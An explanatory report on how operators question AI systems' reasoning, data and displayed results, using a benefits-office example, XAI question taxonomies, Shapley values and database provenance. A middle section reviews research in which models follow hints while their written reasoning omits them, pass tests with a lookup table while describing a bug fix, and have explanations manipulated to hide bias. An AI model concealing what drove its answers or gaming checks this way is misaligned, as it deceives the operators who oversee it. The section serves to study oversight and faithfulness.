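# How operators question an AI system's reasoning, data and results through its interface

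## What it means for an operator to question an AI system

Many people now work with AI systems that search, score or summarise more data than a person could read. A clinician gets a risk score computed from years of patient records, an air traffic controller gets a warning of a conflict between two flights, and an intelligence analyst gets a recommendation to look into certain activity. Each is an operator, meaning a person who uses an AI system's results to do a task and can act on or reject them. Operators in this sense do not include the system's developers or the patients, passengers or suspects whom the results affect.

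An operator who doubts a result, or only wants to know how far to rely on it, needs a way to ask about it. A query is any question about a result that the operator asks through the system's interface, by typing, clicking, filtering or changing an input, and that the system answers. Asking a chatbot about a result is a query, but so is clicking on a figure to see its source or rerunning a calculation with a different income. The explanation interface is the part of the system where a user sees and interacts with explanations.

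A hypothetical benefits office holds 10 million payment records. Every week its AI system compares these with employers' reports of earnings and flags 8,000 possible overpayments. The office has 200 officers to check the flags, so each officer gets 40 cases a week, or eight a day. For each case the officer decides whether to ask the claimant for money back, close the case or investigate further. Nobody reads the 10 million records, which would come to 50,000 per officer, so officers know them mostly from what appears on the screen.

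### Reasoning, data and presentation

Suppose an officer opens a case in which the system has flagged a payment made in March. The officer can ask about three things.

A reasoning query is a question about how the system got from its inputs to a result. Here the operator might ask, "Why did the system flag this payment?", and the answer might be that the employer reported higher earnings than the claimant declared.

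A data query concerns the source, date, completeness and correctness of the records behind the result. The officer might ask "Which employer sent this earnings figure, and when?" and discover that the figure belongs to someone else with the same name. To answer, the system needs provenance, the record of the data and processing steps that produced a result.

A presentation query is about how the system selected, ranked, summarised and displayed its results, and what it left out. For example, an operator could ask, "What is in this claimant's file that the summary does not show?" The answer might be a letter in which the claimant reported the extra earnings in February.

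A good answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the other two. The system can apply a sensible rule to the wrong person's earnings. Even when the rule and the earnings are right, the letter that decides the case can be missing from the screen.

People do not reliably keep such questions apart. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three kinds of explanation: how much each fact about the applicant contributed to the score, what changes would have led to a different outcome, and how the score would move if one fact varied. They generally read the explanations correctly, but when they looked for something an explanation did not contain, they often made up an answer without noticing, for example by treating the shape of a curve as a measure of how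 important a fact was. Further explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. A modified chatbot did better by first telling users why the explanation they were looking at could not support their conclusion, and only then giving them one that could. In an online study with 316 participants, this significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

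The participants in that research were laypeople reading about individual applicants, and the explanations they saw were all about the model's behaviour. An officer who takes a convincing list of reasons as evidence that the underlying records are right would be making a similar mistake, with even less support from the explanation. The study did not test this.

### Queries, fixed explanations and audits

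Many systems offer explanations that the user can only read, such as a sentence, a chart or a highlighted region of an image. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed architecture for explanation systems, defines an explanation as interactive when the user's actions can change which model or explanation the system shows, compares or tests. By this definition, an explanation of a flagged payment is interactive if the officer can change the earnings figure and see whether the flag disappears, but not if it is only a paragraph of reasons beside the payment.

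Being able to question a system, rather than only read a fixed explanation, matters because the first answer often prompts another question. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) reports interviews with 20 designers of AI products at IBM. One had tried LIME, a widely used technique that lists the features behind a single prediction. When a model predicted that a pair of trousers would sell badly, LIME identified the boot cut as a reason. The designer then wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better, which the fixed explanation didn't show.

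Users tend to like explanations they can interact with. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found that participants preferred three interactive displays of a language model's step-by-step reasoning to a plain text version. Preference is weak evidence that people catch more errors, though, and much of the research on explanations involves no questioning. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) counted 44 user studies with interactive interfaces and 42 with static explanations that researchers had prepared in advance.

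An audit differs from a query in who asks and when. Auditors are specialists, they usually work after people have acted on the results, and they can spend weeks on a sample of cases. The officer asks in the middle of a task, about the case at hand, while it is still possible to reject the result. Speed therefore counts for the officer in a way that it does not for the auditor: Labarta and colleagues cite research which found that a system must respond within about a second to avoid interrupting the user's train of thought. Both kinds of questioning need the same stored material, however. If the office does not keep track of which version of the model and which state of the data produced a flag, neither the officer in March nor the auditor in December can find out. (Some laws require such records for auditing.)

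### From MYCIN to DARPA's programme

The idea that users should be able to question a program goes back to the 1970s. MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections and their treatment, was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human experts. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of its builders, added a command called RULE that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, recounts that the team realised the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY, added a HOW command, and built a "history tree", a record of the goals the program had pursued and the rules it had tried for each.

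*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a physician questions MYCIN's reasoning. The program displays a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN responds that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established about the organism (its reaction to the Gram stain, its shape and its response to oxygen) and prints the rule it is testing: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. Typing WHY again brings up the goal one level higher, which is to identify the organism. The physician can also type HOW to see the basis for something MYCIN has already established. For the response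 to oxygen, MYCIN names the rule and gives the weights. For the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question that the physician had answered.

That last reply is an early answer to a data query. MYCIN traced the fact to its source, the person asking, but could not check whether the laboratory had read the stain correctly.

At the end of a session the physician could also type questions in ordinary English, such as why the program had ruled out streptococcus. To answer such a question, MYCIN looked for the rules that would have led to the other conclusion and reported why it had not used them.

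The team knew that MYCIN's explanations were limited. The program could print a rule but had no information about the medical mechanism that made the rule true. It treated each question in isolation, so users had to repeat all the details in a follow-up, and it sometimes misinterpreted what they were asking. Some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on the patient and on what the user already knew. Even so, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a clinical advice program in the team's survey of 200 physicians.

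Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the result. MYCIN's explanations were almost automatically faithful because the program printed the rules it had used. Later systems lost this advantage. A neural network has no readable rules to print, so its developers usually have to compute an explanation separately, and that explanation can misdescribe how the network produced its result.

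The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, took up this problem in a programme on explainable AI that began in May 2017. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for researchers who might apply, listed "explainable models" and "explanation interface" as separate items. The first requires machine learning work to build models whose workings lend themselves to explanation, and the second requires design work to give users an explanation in a usable form and a way to respond to it. The separation is useful because either can fail without the other. The officer may see only a score from a model that its developers understand perfectly, or a clear, responsive interface may present an explanation that is not faithful to the model.

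In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe a user much like the operators in this report: an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a system that searches large collections of data. The algorithms often raise false alarms, and the analyst must decide which recommendations to report and which to pursue. Gunning and Aha list six questions that such a user should be able to answer: why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. All six are about the system's behaviour, and none is directly about which records a recommendation is based on or what the analyst's screen leaves out.

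Chromik and Butz define the explanation interface as all the output of an explainable system that the user can directly interact with, a definition that *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) calls rigorous. It can include queries about data and presentation, although most research has focused on reasoning.

### The types of question

In an early attempt to list what users ask, Brian Lim and Anind Dey collected questions from many people online about context-aware applications, which are programs that react to circumstances such as the user's location. Four of their question types recur throughout the later literature: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, what it would do if the circumstances were different, and how to get a different result. Their list also included questions about inputs, outputs and certainty.

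Liao and colleagues adapted this scheme to machine learning. They reviewed the available explanation methods, worked out which questions each could answer, and added questions about the training data, the output and the model's performance. The resulting XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank has nine main categories. The last column of the table applies them to the benefits office.

| Category | What the user wants to know | A benefits officer's version |
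|---|---|---|
| Input | What data the model learned from | Did the training cases include self-employed people? |
| Output | What the system produces and how to use it | Does a flag mean a mistake or suspected fraud? |
| Performance | How often and in what way the system errs | How many of last month's flags were wrong? |
| How | The model's overall logic | What does the system look for in a payment? |
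| Why | The reasons for one result | Why did it flag this payment? |
| Why not | The reasons it did not give another result | Why did it not flag the same amount in February? |
| What if | The effect of a change in the case | What if I take out the second employer? |
| How to be that | What change would give a different result | How much lower must earnings be to remove the flag? |
| How to still be this | What changes would leave the result as it is | How far off can the earnings figure be before the flag goes? |

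The How question requires a global explanation, which describes how the model works in general, while the Why question requires a local explanation, which concerns a single result. An officer with eight cases a day will mostly need local explanations, but a manager deciding whether to keep using the system will find global ones more useful.

In the IBM interviews, designers often ranked Why questions at the top. They said users asked these after surprising results, and that the techniques fell short here because a list of reasons for an unexpected result does not explain why the expected one did not appear. What if and related questions ranked low, with only three from users, though several designers thought people would want such features once they had seen them. The researchers gathered 170 user questions, of which their categories covered 124. Many of the other 46 were too specific to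 one product to generalise. The rest included questions about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and what other people's experience with it has been. The researchers point out that the questions came from designers' accounts of what users ask, not from users directly.

The Question Bank started from what existing methods could explain, so its coverage of data is limited. "Input" means training data, which leaves no obvious place for a question such as which employer sent this claimant's earnings figure. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, found similar gaps when they watched 12 art historians think aloud while searching museum collections with an AI image retrieval system. They compared the historians' remarks with the 49 questions then in the bank and had to add 11 more, most of them data or presentation queries. The new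 questions included where a retrieved item comes from, what range of items the system can return and how many, and why it displays particular items before the user has asked for anything. Others were about the controls on the screen. Twelve people using one tool cannot show how common these questions are elsewhere, but the historians raised them unprompted while searching for their own research.

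### The errors at stake

Cappuccio and colleagues write that a lack of transparency prevents users from questioning an AI system's decisions, which may allow harmful biases to go unnoticed. They offer this as background and do not test it. The claim is plausible, but a system that answers questions is little help to an operator who does not ask any. Automation bias is the tendency to check too little, and so to follow an automated suggestion or miss a problem the system did not flag. An officer with this bias might confirm all 40 flags, or miss an obvious overpayment in the same file because the system did not flag it.

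A single-task error affects one result, and someone could catch it by examining that case. For example, a single data query would expose the earnings figure that belongs to another person of the same name. A persistent error has a lasting cause, such as a wrong record or a biased rule, and recurs until somebody fixes the cause. Suppose that some claimants are paid every four weeks, so that two paydays occasionally fall in one calendar month, and the system mistakes this for a doubling of their earnings. If this mistake accounted for one flag in a hundred, it would produce 80 wrong flags a week. If those flags were spread at random over 200 officers, about two in three officers would see none of them in any given week.

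## Questioning the reasoning behind a result

Unlike MYCIN, a modern scoring model usually has no rule to print, so software has to test the model to answer an operator's questions about its reasoning. The software withholds or changes an input, or searches for a change that would alter the result, and reports the effect on the output. Many of these methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on almost any model.

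### Feature attribution

The usual answer to a Why question is a feature attribution, which gives each input, or feature, a number for how much it contributed to one result. Suppose the benefits system scores every payment from 0 to 1, where a higher score means an overpayment is more likely, and flags any payment that scores above 0.40. The March payment scored 0.70. For simplicity, suppose the model uses only two features, the income the employer reported and the claimant's address.

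One common method calculates Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. It starts from the score the model would give with each combination of features known. (For an unknown feature, the software typically fills in values from other cases and averages the scores.)

| Features known | Score |
|---|---|
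| None | 0.10 |
| Income only | 0.30 |
| Address only | 0.20 |
| Income and address | 0.70 |

How much a feature adds depends on what the model already has. If income comes first, it adds 0.20, and the address then adds 0.40. If the address comes first, it adds 0.10, and income then adds 0.50. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

- Income: (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35
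- Address: (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25

The two values sum to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.70. Shapley values always add up this way. The same rule works for any number of features, but ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

An officer could easily misread the result. Income alone adds 0.20 to the score, and the address alone adds 0.10. The other 0.30 appears only when the model has both, and the method splits it equally between them. If the officer discovers that the address is wrong and subtracts the 0.25 attributed to it from the score of 0.70, the result is 0.45, which is still above the threshold. But the model's score without the address is 0.30, well below the threshold. The score with the correct address might be different again, and the officer would have to rerun the model to find out.

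CREST, a British research centre on security threats, notes that a short list of features suits people's limited working memory. However, it warns that people can rationalise almost any combination of features, particularly if the explanation fits what they already believed.

### Contrasts, counterfactuals and reruns

A "Why not" question requires a comparison. An officer who asks why the system did not flag the same amount in February wants to know what differed between the two months, not everything that contributed to the March score. The interface can copy the March values into the February case one at a time and report which of them raises the score above 0.40.

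The software answers a "How to be that" question by searching for a change to the inputs, usually the smallest one, that would give a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, the flag might have disappeared if the reported earnings had been £15 lower. There are often several such changes, and designers have to rule out useless ones, such as a different date of birth. A loan applicant would read a counterfactual as advice on what to change, but it is more useful to the officer as a measure of how easily the flag could disappear, because a £15 gap could come from a rounding difference.

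With a What if question, the operator chooses the change and the system reruns the model. CREST gives the example of a refused loan applicant who asks what would happen if their outgoings were lower, and recommends that analysts be able to test how sensitive a model is to each feature in the same way. The answer only describes how the model behaves. If the officer enters a lower income and the flag disappears, the model responds to income, but the original income figure may still be right. If the changed inputs form a combination that was not in the training data, such as a full-time salary for two hours of work a week, the new score means little.

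The officer can learn about the original flag from a rerun only if the system can still reproduce that flag. Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017) proposed in *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* that AI systems record the computations behind a decision so that people can replay them later with the original or altered inputs. Their example is a false alarm in a video security system. An investigator could replay the footage with parts of the picture masked to find what set off the alarm, or look for similar past footage that led to the same decision. In the benefits office, a replay of the March flag in June should return 0.70. If it returns 0.55, the model, the software or a record has changed, and a what-if test run in June would test a different computation from the one that produced the flag.

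### Asking in ordinary language

With a dashboard, the operator has to know which of these methods to use and where to find it. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system, TalkToModel, that lets people type the question instead. A language model translates the question into a short program made of fixed operations. The system runs the program on the scoring model and its data, then uses a template to turn the output into a sentence.

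A user of a diabetes model might ask how likely men over 20 would be to have the disease if their glucose were ten units lower. The program selects the men, then those over 20, subtracts ten from their glucose values and computes the model's predictions for the changed group. Other operations produce attributions, search for counterfactuals or look for patterns in the model's mistakes. The user can also ask a follow-up such as "What if they were twenty years older?", because one operation retrieves the previous selection. The operations cover 30 of the 31 questions that Slack and colleagues took from the XAI Question Bank.

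The language model can write only programs that the system's grammar allows, and it does not write the replies. This stops it from making up a result, but it can still misunderstand the question, and the user may then get a correct answer to a different question. The reply templates give some protection because they repeat which group and which change the system used. In tests, the best version produced exactly the right program for 77% of questions about diabetes data, 66% about criminal reoffending and 64% about credit. For combinations of operations that were not in its training examples, the rates were 24% to 51%.

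TalkToModel also has to choose an attribution method, because the methods define importance differently and can disagree. LIME fits a simple linear model to predictions near the case, while SHAP computes Shapley values. The system runs several versions and roughly tests how faithful each explanation is to the model by making small random changes to its top-ranked features. It selects the explanation for which these changes change the prediction most.

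Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without machine learning experience, and 13 people with machine learning training. Each participant used each tool to answer five questions about a diabetes model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one prediction. The healthcare workers answered 86% of the questions with TalkToModel, and 92% of those answers were correct. With the dashboard they answered 75%, and 66% of those answers were correct. They therefore answered about 79% of all the questions correctly with TalkToModel and about 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

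Every question in the study had a correct answer that both tools could supply, so the results show that conversation makes explanations easier to get. The study did not test whether explanations help people catch errors, because participants did not have to judge whether a prediction was wrong.

### Written reasoning and action logs

A large language model can produce an explanation of its own answer. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an operator may read these steps as the reasons for the answer. An agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as searching a database, opening files or running code. The software that runs the agent can log each action.

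Suppose the benefits office has an agent that reads a claimant's file and recommends whether to ask the claimant to repay money. The agent writes that it compared the claimant's declarations with the employer's reports for all 12 months. But the log, which lists every file the agent opened, shows only three monthly reports. The officer can tell from this that the written account is wrong, without knowing how the model works.

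An operator can use a log to confirm which records the agent retrieved, what its searches returned, and which calculations it ran and when, because separate software writes the log as the actions happen. The model's own account is not enough to confirm any of this, because it is more text generated by the same model and may not match what the agent did.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) deals with a similar mismatch in programming. A model receives faulty code and some visible tests, and earns a reward in training if its repair passes them. It can pass by submitting a lookup table of the expected answers while its written reasoning describes an analysis of the bug. Anyone who opens the submitted code can see the table.

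However, the log shows the officer that the agent opened a letter, but not whether the letter affected the recommendation. Finding out requires rerunning the agent without the letter, and a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs. Redwood Research, in *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, found large variation in one service's outputs even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A fair comparison therefore needs several runs with the letter and several without. The log also has to keep the original output, since a rerun may not reproduce it.

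### Whether the written reasoning is the real reason

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what would make written reasoning a faithful explanation. The answer has to depend on every step, and the steps have to include every critical cause. They also want the steps to be logically sound, though they accept that a faithful account of bad reasoning would include its errors. Many researchers assume that chains of thought meet this standard. Of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, 217 treated it as an account of how the model reached its answers, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

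Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports the study's design and main results. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests and added hints that pointed to one of the options. The hints ranged from a user's remark that the answer was probably A to what looked like leaked grading code. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably changed its answer, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so an operator should not take detail as a sign of honesty. When further training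 by trial and reward led a model to exploit hints more, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%, with little relation to their size. It also depended on the type of hint:

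| What the hint told the model | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this option | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

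An earlier decision and the opinion of someone with authority had the lowest rates, and they are the influences most likely to occur in an office. If a senior officer has written in the file that the case is an obvious fraud, the note may affect the agent's recommendation without appearing in its reasoning.

If the interface shows only the final answer, an operator would miss most of the models' acknowledgements of the hint. Using a cruder count of keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Many newer commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning.

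The exact percentages are uncertain. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost double Anthropic's, perhaps because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automated classifiers to the same cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 13 percentage points. Redwood Research could not reproduce Anthropic's DeepSeek results. It found far more faithful reasoning than Anthropic had when it used a recent Claude model as the judge, but an older judge gave a figure close to Anthropic's.

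Newer models still have this problem. Redwood Research tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 series, and all of them followed some hints. The GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, whereas the earlier GPT-5 was fairly faithful, though this comparison is based on summaries of the models' reasoning.

Most of these tests put the hint in the prompt, but an agent that searches a large archive gets most of its information from the documents and records its tools return. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied what difference the hint's source makes in 15 open-weight models. They asked the models about contested matters, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included a hint about the user's leanings. The hint came either in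 the user's message or through a tool, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

Gema and colleagues then counted how often, when an answer followed the user's leanings, the reasoning recorded a decision to do so. In every model, the rate was lower when the clue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, even with identical wording, and lower for raw material than for a summary. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. A related gap, in how often models followed a clue without recording it, narrowed in seven models and widened in four. The questions concerned opinions, and the researchers scripted the tool's use, so the rates may not apply to a question about an overpayment. The direction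 of the difference is still worrying for operators with large datasets, because their agents get nearly all their information through tools, much of it raw.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an account that leaves out a hint is not necessarily false, because any short text omits some of what influenced an answer. When they sampled one small model 16 times on questions with a professor's hint, the chance that at least one attempt mentioned the hint was close to 90%. For two other models it stayed below 50%, and for hints in metadata or visual marks extra attempts made little difference. The distinction matters to researchers, but the officer usually reads only one account, and an omission can hide a bad reason as effectively as a false statement can.

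METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a stronger defence in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so METR tried clues that models could use only by working through them in writing. It found three runs out of 21,272 in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. A second AI model, which read the reasoning without seeing the clue, detected clue use 99.3% of the time across easy and hard clues, and wrongly reported it in about 4% of the runs that had no clue. However, METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues.

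*CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* found a similar pattern in newer models. With simple hints, the rate at which models followed a hint without disclosing it exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and by 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the rate was close to the baseline. This suggests that an agent reconciling a year of payslips will probably show the steps in its written reasoning, but a one-line note from a colleague can influence the agent without appearing there.

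### Using a doubtful explanation

How much an unfaithful account matters depends on how it fails. Barez and colleagues describe research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used something like a memorised table of approximate sums alongside a more exact calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying. Barez and colleagues treat such an account as incomplete rather than false, and useful if someone validates it. They judge other failures more harshly, such as when the model was given a hint that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4, worked backwards from 4 and invented arithmetic to reach it.

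The officer can often avoid the problem by checking the evidence that a stated reason refers to. If the explanation cites the employer's report for March, the officer can open that report. If the report is about another person, it doesn't justify reclaiming the money, whether or not it led to the model's result.

An operator needs a what-if query to test whether the report was the real reason. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. If the agent makes the same recommendation without the report, the report was not decisive.

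Attributions have exposed real faults in this way. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) describes an apparently accurate classifier of wolves and huskies that LIME showed was relying on snow in the background. Another classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag that often appeared in horse photographs. An attribution did not have to be complete to be useful, because once it pointed to the snow, anyone could test the model on a picture of a husky in the snow.

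An explanation does not point the officer to factors it leaves out, and people can deliberately manipulate explanations. Biecek and Samek cite research on "fairwashing", in which someone alters inputs or training data so that explanations conceal a model's biased reasoning. Displaying the action log beside the written reasoning helps the officer spot omissions, such as records the agent opened but did not mention.

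## Questioning the data behind a result

An action log can show that a system opened an earnings report, but not whether the report was correct, up to date or about the right person. To find out, the officer needs data queries, which can concern three bodies of data.

The inputs are the values the system used for this case, such as the claimant's earnings in March. The consulted databases are the ones the system searched for those values or compared them with, such as a national register of jobs. The training data is the examples the model learned from, such as 300,000 payments that officers had already investigated. The three are easy to confuse because an earnings figure can appear in all of them. But a wrong input may affect only one case, a wrong register entry can affect every case that uses it, and a fault in the training data can affect any score until the developers retrain the model.

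| Body of data | What the officer may need to ask | What the system must store |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Who reported these earnings, for which month, and has anyone corrected them? | The exact value used, its source and dates, any conflicting values, and later corrections |
| Consulted databases | How recent is the register, whom does it leave out, and how did the system find this person in it? | The version of each database, the search, the records it returned, and the matching rule |
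| Training data | Which years and kinds of claimant did the past cases cover, and who decided that they were overpayments? | A description of the collection, its known gaps, the source of its labels, and the model versions that used it |

The system has to store at least two dates for each input: the period it refers to and the time each version arrived. Suppose an employer reports on 2 April that the claimant earned £1,240 in March. The system flags the payment on 3 April, and on 10 April the employer corrects the figure to £940. If an officer opens the case on 15 April and sees only the new figure, they can't tell why the system flagged the payment. If they see only the old one, they may ask for money back based on a figure that the employer has withdrawn.

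A blank earnings field can mean that the claimant earned nothing or that nobody sent a report. Many models need a number in either case, so the software may fill the blank with an average. The interface should mark such values. If a payslip and an employer's report disagree, the interface should show both, along with the rule the system used to choose between them.

When a system consults a database, the database's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. If a job register leaves out self-employed people, finding no entry for someone is weak evidence that they are out of work.

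The officer can rarely correct the training data but may still have good reason to ask about it. If the past cases included few people paid every four weeks, the model had little chance to learn how their earnings fall across calendar months. And if claimants later won appeals but nobody changed the labels on their cases, the model learned from decisions that the office itself had reversed. (Some rules oblige developers to disclose such information.)

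### Where a database result comes from

Researchers have exact definitions of provenance for the results of database queries. In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished between the source data that influenced whether a result exists and the location that a value in the result came from.

Suppose an employment record, *a*, lists a worker at 14 Mill Road, and an address record, *b*, lists the claimant at the same address. The match suggests the claimant has an undeclared job. Another record, *c*, shows a duplicate claim for the same period. The system flags the case if it finds either an address match or a duplicate claim.

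Where-provenance identifies the exact field from which the query copied a value. If the flag displays "14 Mill Road", that value's where-provenance might be the address field of record *b*. According to *Language-integrated provenance* (2016), people commonly ask for where-provenance to find the source of incorrect or surprising data.

Why-provenance lists sets of records, where each set is enough to produce the result. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) calls such a set a witness. The flag has two witnesses: *a* and *b* together, and *c* alone.

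Where-provenance can depend on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues describe a travel database with one table of agencies and another of tours. Two queries for agencies that offer boat trips return identical rows, but one copies the agency's name from the agencies table and the other copies it from the tours table. Similarly, the address on the officer's screen might come from *a* even though *b* contains the same text. An officer who follows the link to *a* and finds nothing wrong has not yet checked *b*.

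### Provenance polynomials

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, showed how to record the way records combine. Each record gets a variable. When a query needs two records together, it multiplies their variables, and when it can reach the same result in more than one way, it adds the alternatives. The result is a provenance polynomial. For the flag it is:

*a*·*b* + *c*

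The officer can test the flag by entering 1 for each true record and 0 for each false or missing one. If the claimant moved out of 14 Mill Road a year ago, for example, *b* is false.

| Situation | Calculation | Effect on the flag |
|---|---|---|
| All three records hold | 1·1 + 1 = 2 | It stands, for two separate reasons |
| *b* is false, and there is a duplicate claim | 1·0 + 1 = 1 | It stands, because of the duplicate claim alone |
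| *b* is false, and there is no duplicate claim | 1·0 + 0 = 0 | It disappears |

In the second situation, the flag remains but the reason for it changes. The officer should drop the allegation of an undeclared job and investigate the duplicate claim, which may involve a different sum of money. The office can also search its stored polynomials for *b* to find other flags based on the same address record.

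An operator could not run this test with a plain list of contributing records, because the list "*a*, *b*, *c*" would be the same if the system required all three. In that case the polynomial would be *a*·*b*·*c*, and a false *b* would always remove the flag. Green and colleagues give an example in which two query results both involve records *r* and *s*, but one has the polynomial 2*s*² + *rs* and the other 2*r*² + *rs*. If *r* turns out to be unreliable, the first result still holds because *s* alone can produce it, but the second does not.

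The officer can already tell from the two witnesses whether the flag survives. The polynomial also shows how many ways there are to derive the flag and how often each way uses a record. As *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) explains, a database that stores polynomials can reuse them for other calculations, including trust, security and probability. Suppose *a* is 90% likely to be right, *b* 80% and *c* 50%, and that these chances are independent. The address match then has a 72% chance of being sound, and the chance that at least one reason holds is 0.72 + 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.86. Putting the probabilities straight into the polynomial would give 1.22, because that counts twice the cases in which both reasons hold. Green and colleagues' method avoids this by treating the variables as events and combining them before computing a probability.

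Setting *b* to 0 shows what happens if the office removes the record, but not what happens if the office corrects it. The claimant's new address might match another employment record, and the office would have to rerun the query to find out.

Rules that depend on something being absent cause a different problem. If a rule flags anyone who has earnings and has not declared them, deleting a declaration creates a flag. *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (2017) describes a small network where a statement containing a negation stays true after two links disappear, but setting the variables for those links to 0 wrongly makes it false. A correct update also has to track absent facts. *Data Flow Control* (2026) notes that there is still no universally accepted form of polynomial for operations that depend on absence, or for calculations over a moving window, such as average earnings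 in the past three months.

A polynomial also does not explain what a machine learning model does with the records. For that step, the system may have only coarse-grained provenance, which *The lifecycle of provenance metadata and its associated challenges and opportunities* (2016) describes as a record of each operation's inputs and outputs. The officer can trace the earnings figure as far as the scoring model, but needs a what-if query to learn whether the figure affected the score.

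A system can compute provenance in advance or on demand. Cheney and colleagues call the first approach eager. The query carries extra annotations with the data, which takes time and storage but still works if the source data disappears. The lazy approach stores nothing extra and works out the provenance when someone asks, so it needs the original data. If the office overwrites its address register every month, a lazy system can't explain in June a flag it raised in March.

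### Why a result is missing

An officer may also want to know why the system did not flag something. Why-not provenance explains why a result is missing from a database query. It differs from the "Why not" question about a scoring model, which compares two scores.

Suppose a claimant mentions a job in January that the system never flagged. The query may have failed to match the addresses because one record contained "14 Mill Rd" and the other "14 Mill Road". Or the data may be incomplete because the employer never sent a report. In the first case, the system can show the step at which the claimant's records dropped out, and in the second, it can describe a record that would have produced the flag.

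Usually, any of a great many absent records would have changed the result. If a report from any of 20,000 employers in any of 12 months would have been enough, there are 240,000 possible missing reports. Glavic, Köhler and colleagues (2015) point out in *Towards Constraint-based Explanations for Answers and Non-Answers* that explanations listing every such record can be too large to help a user, and they propose logical constraints that describe many cases at once. The officer would then see a single sentence saying that no employer reported earnings for this person that year.

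### When the system writes the database query

Many systems let operators ask about data in ordinary language. A language model translates the question, as in TalkToModel, but here the output is SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The system then runs the query and summarises the rows it returns.

Here too, the translation can be wrong even when the query runs without errors. Suppose the officer asks how many payments a claimant received while working. The query compares the date of each payment with the dates of the job, but a payment on 2 April covers March. If the job ended on 31 March, the query misses that payment, so the count is too low even though every row returned is genuine.

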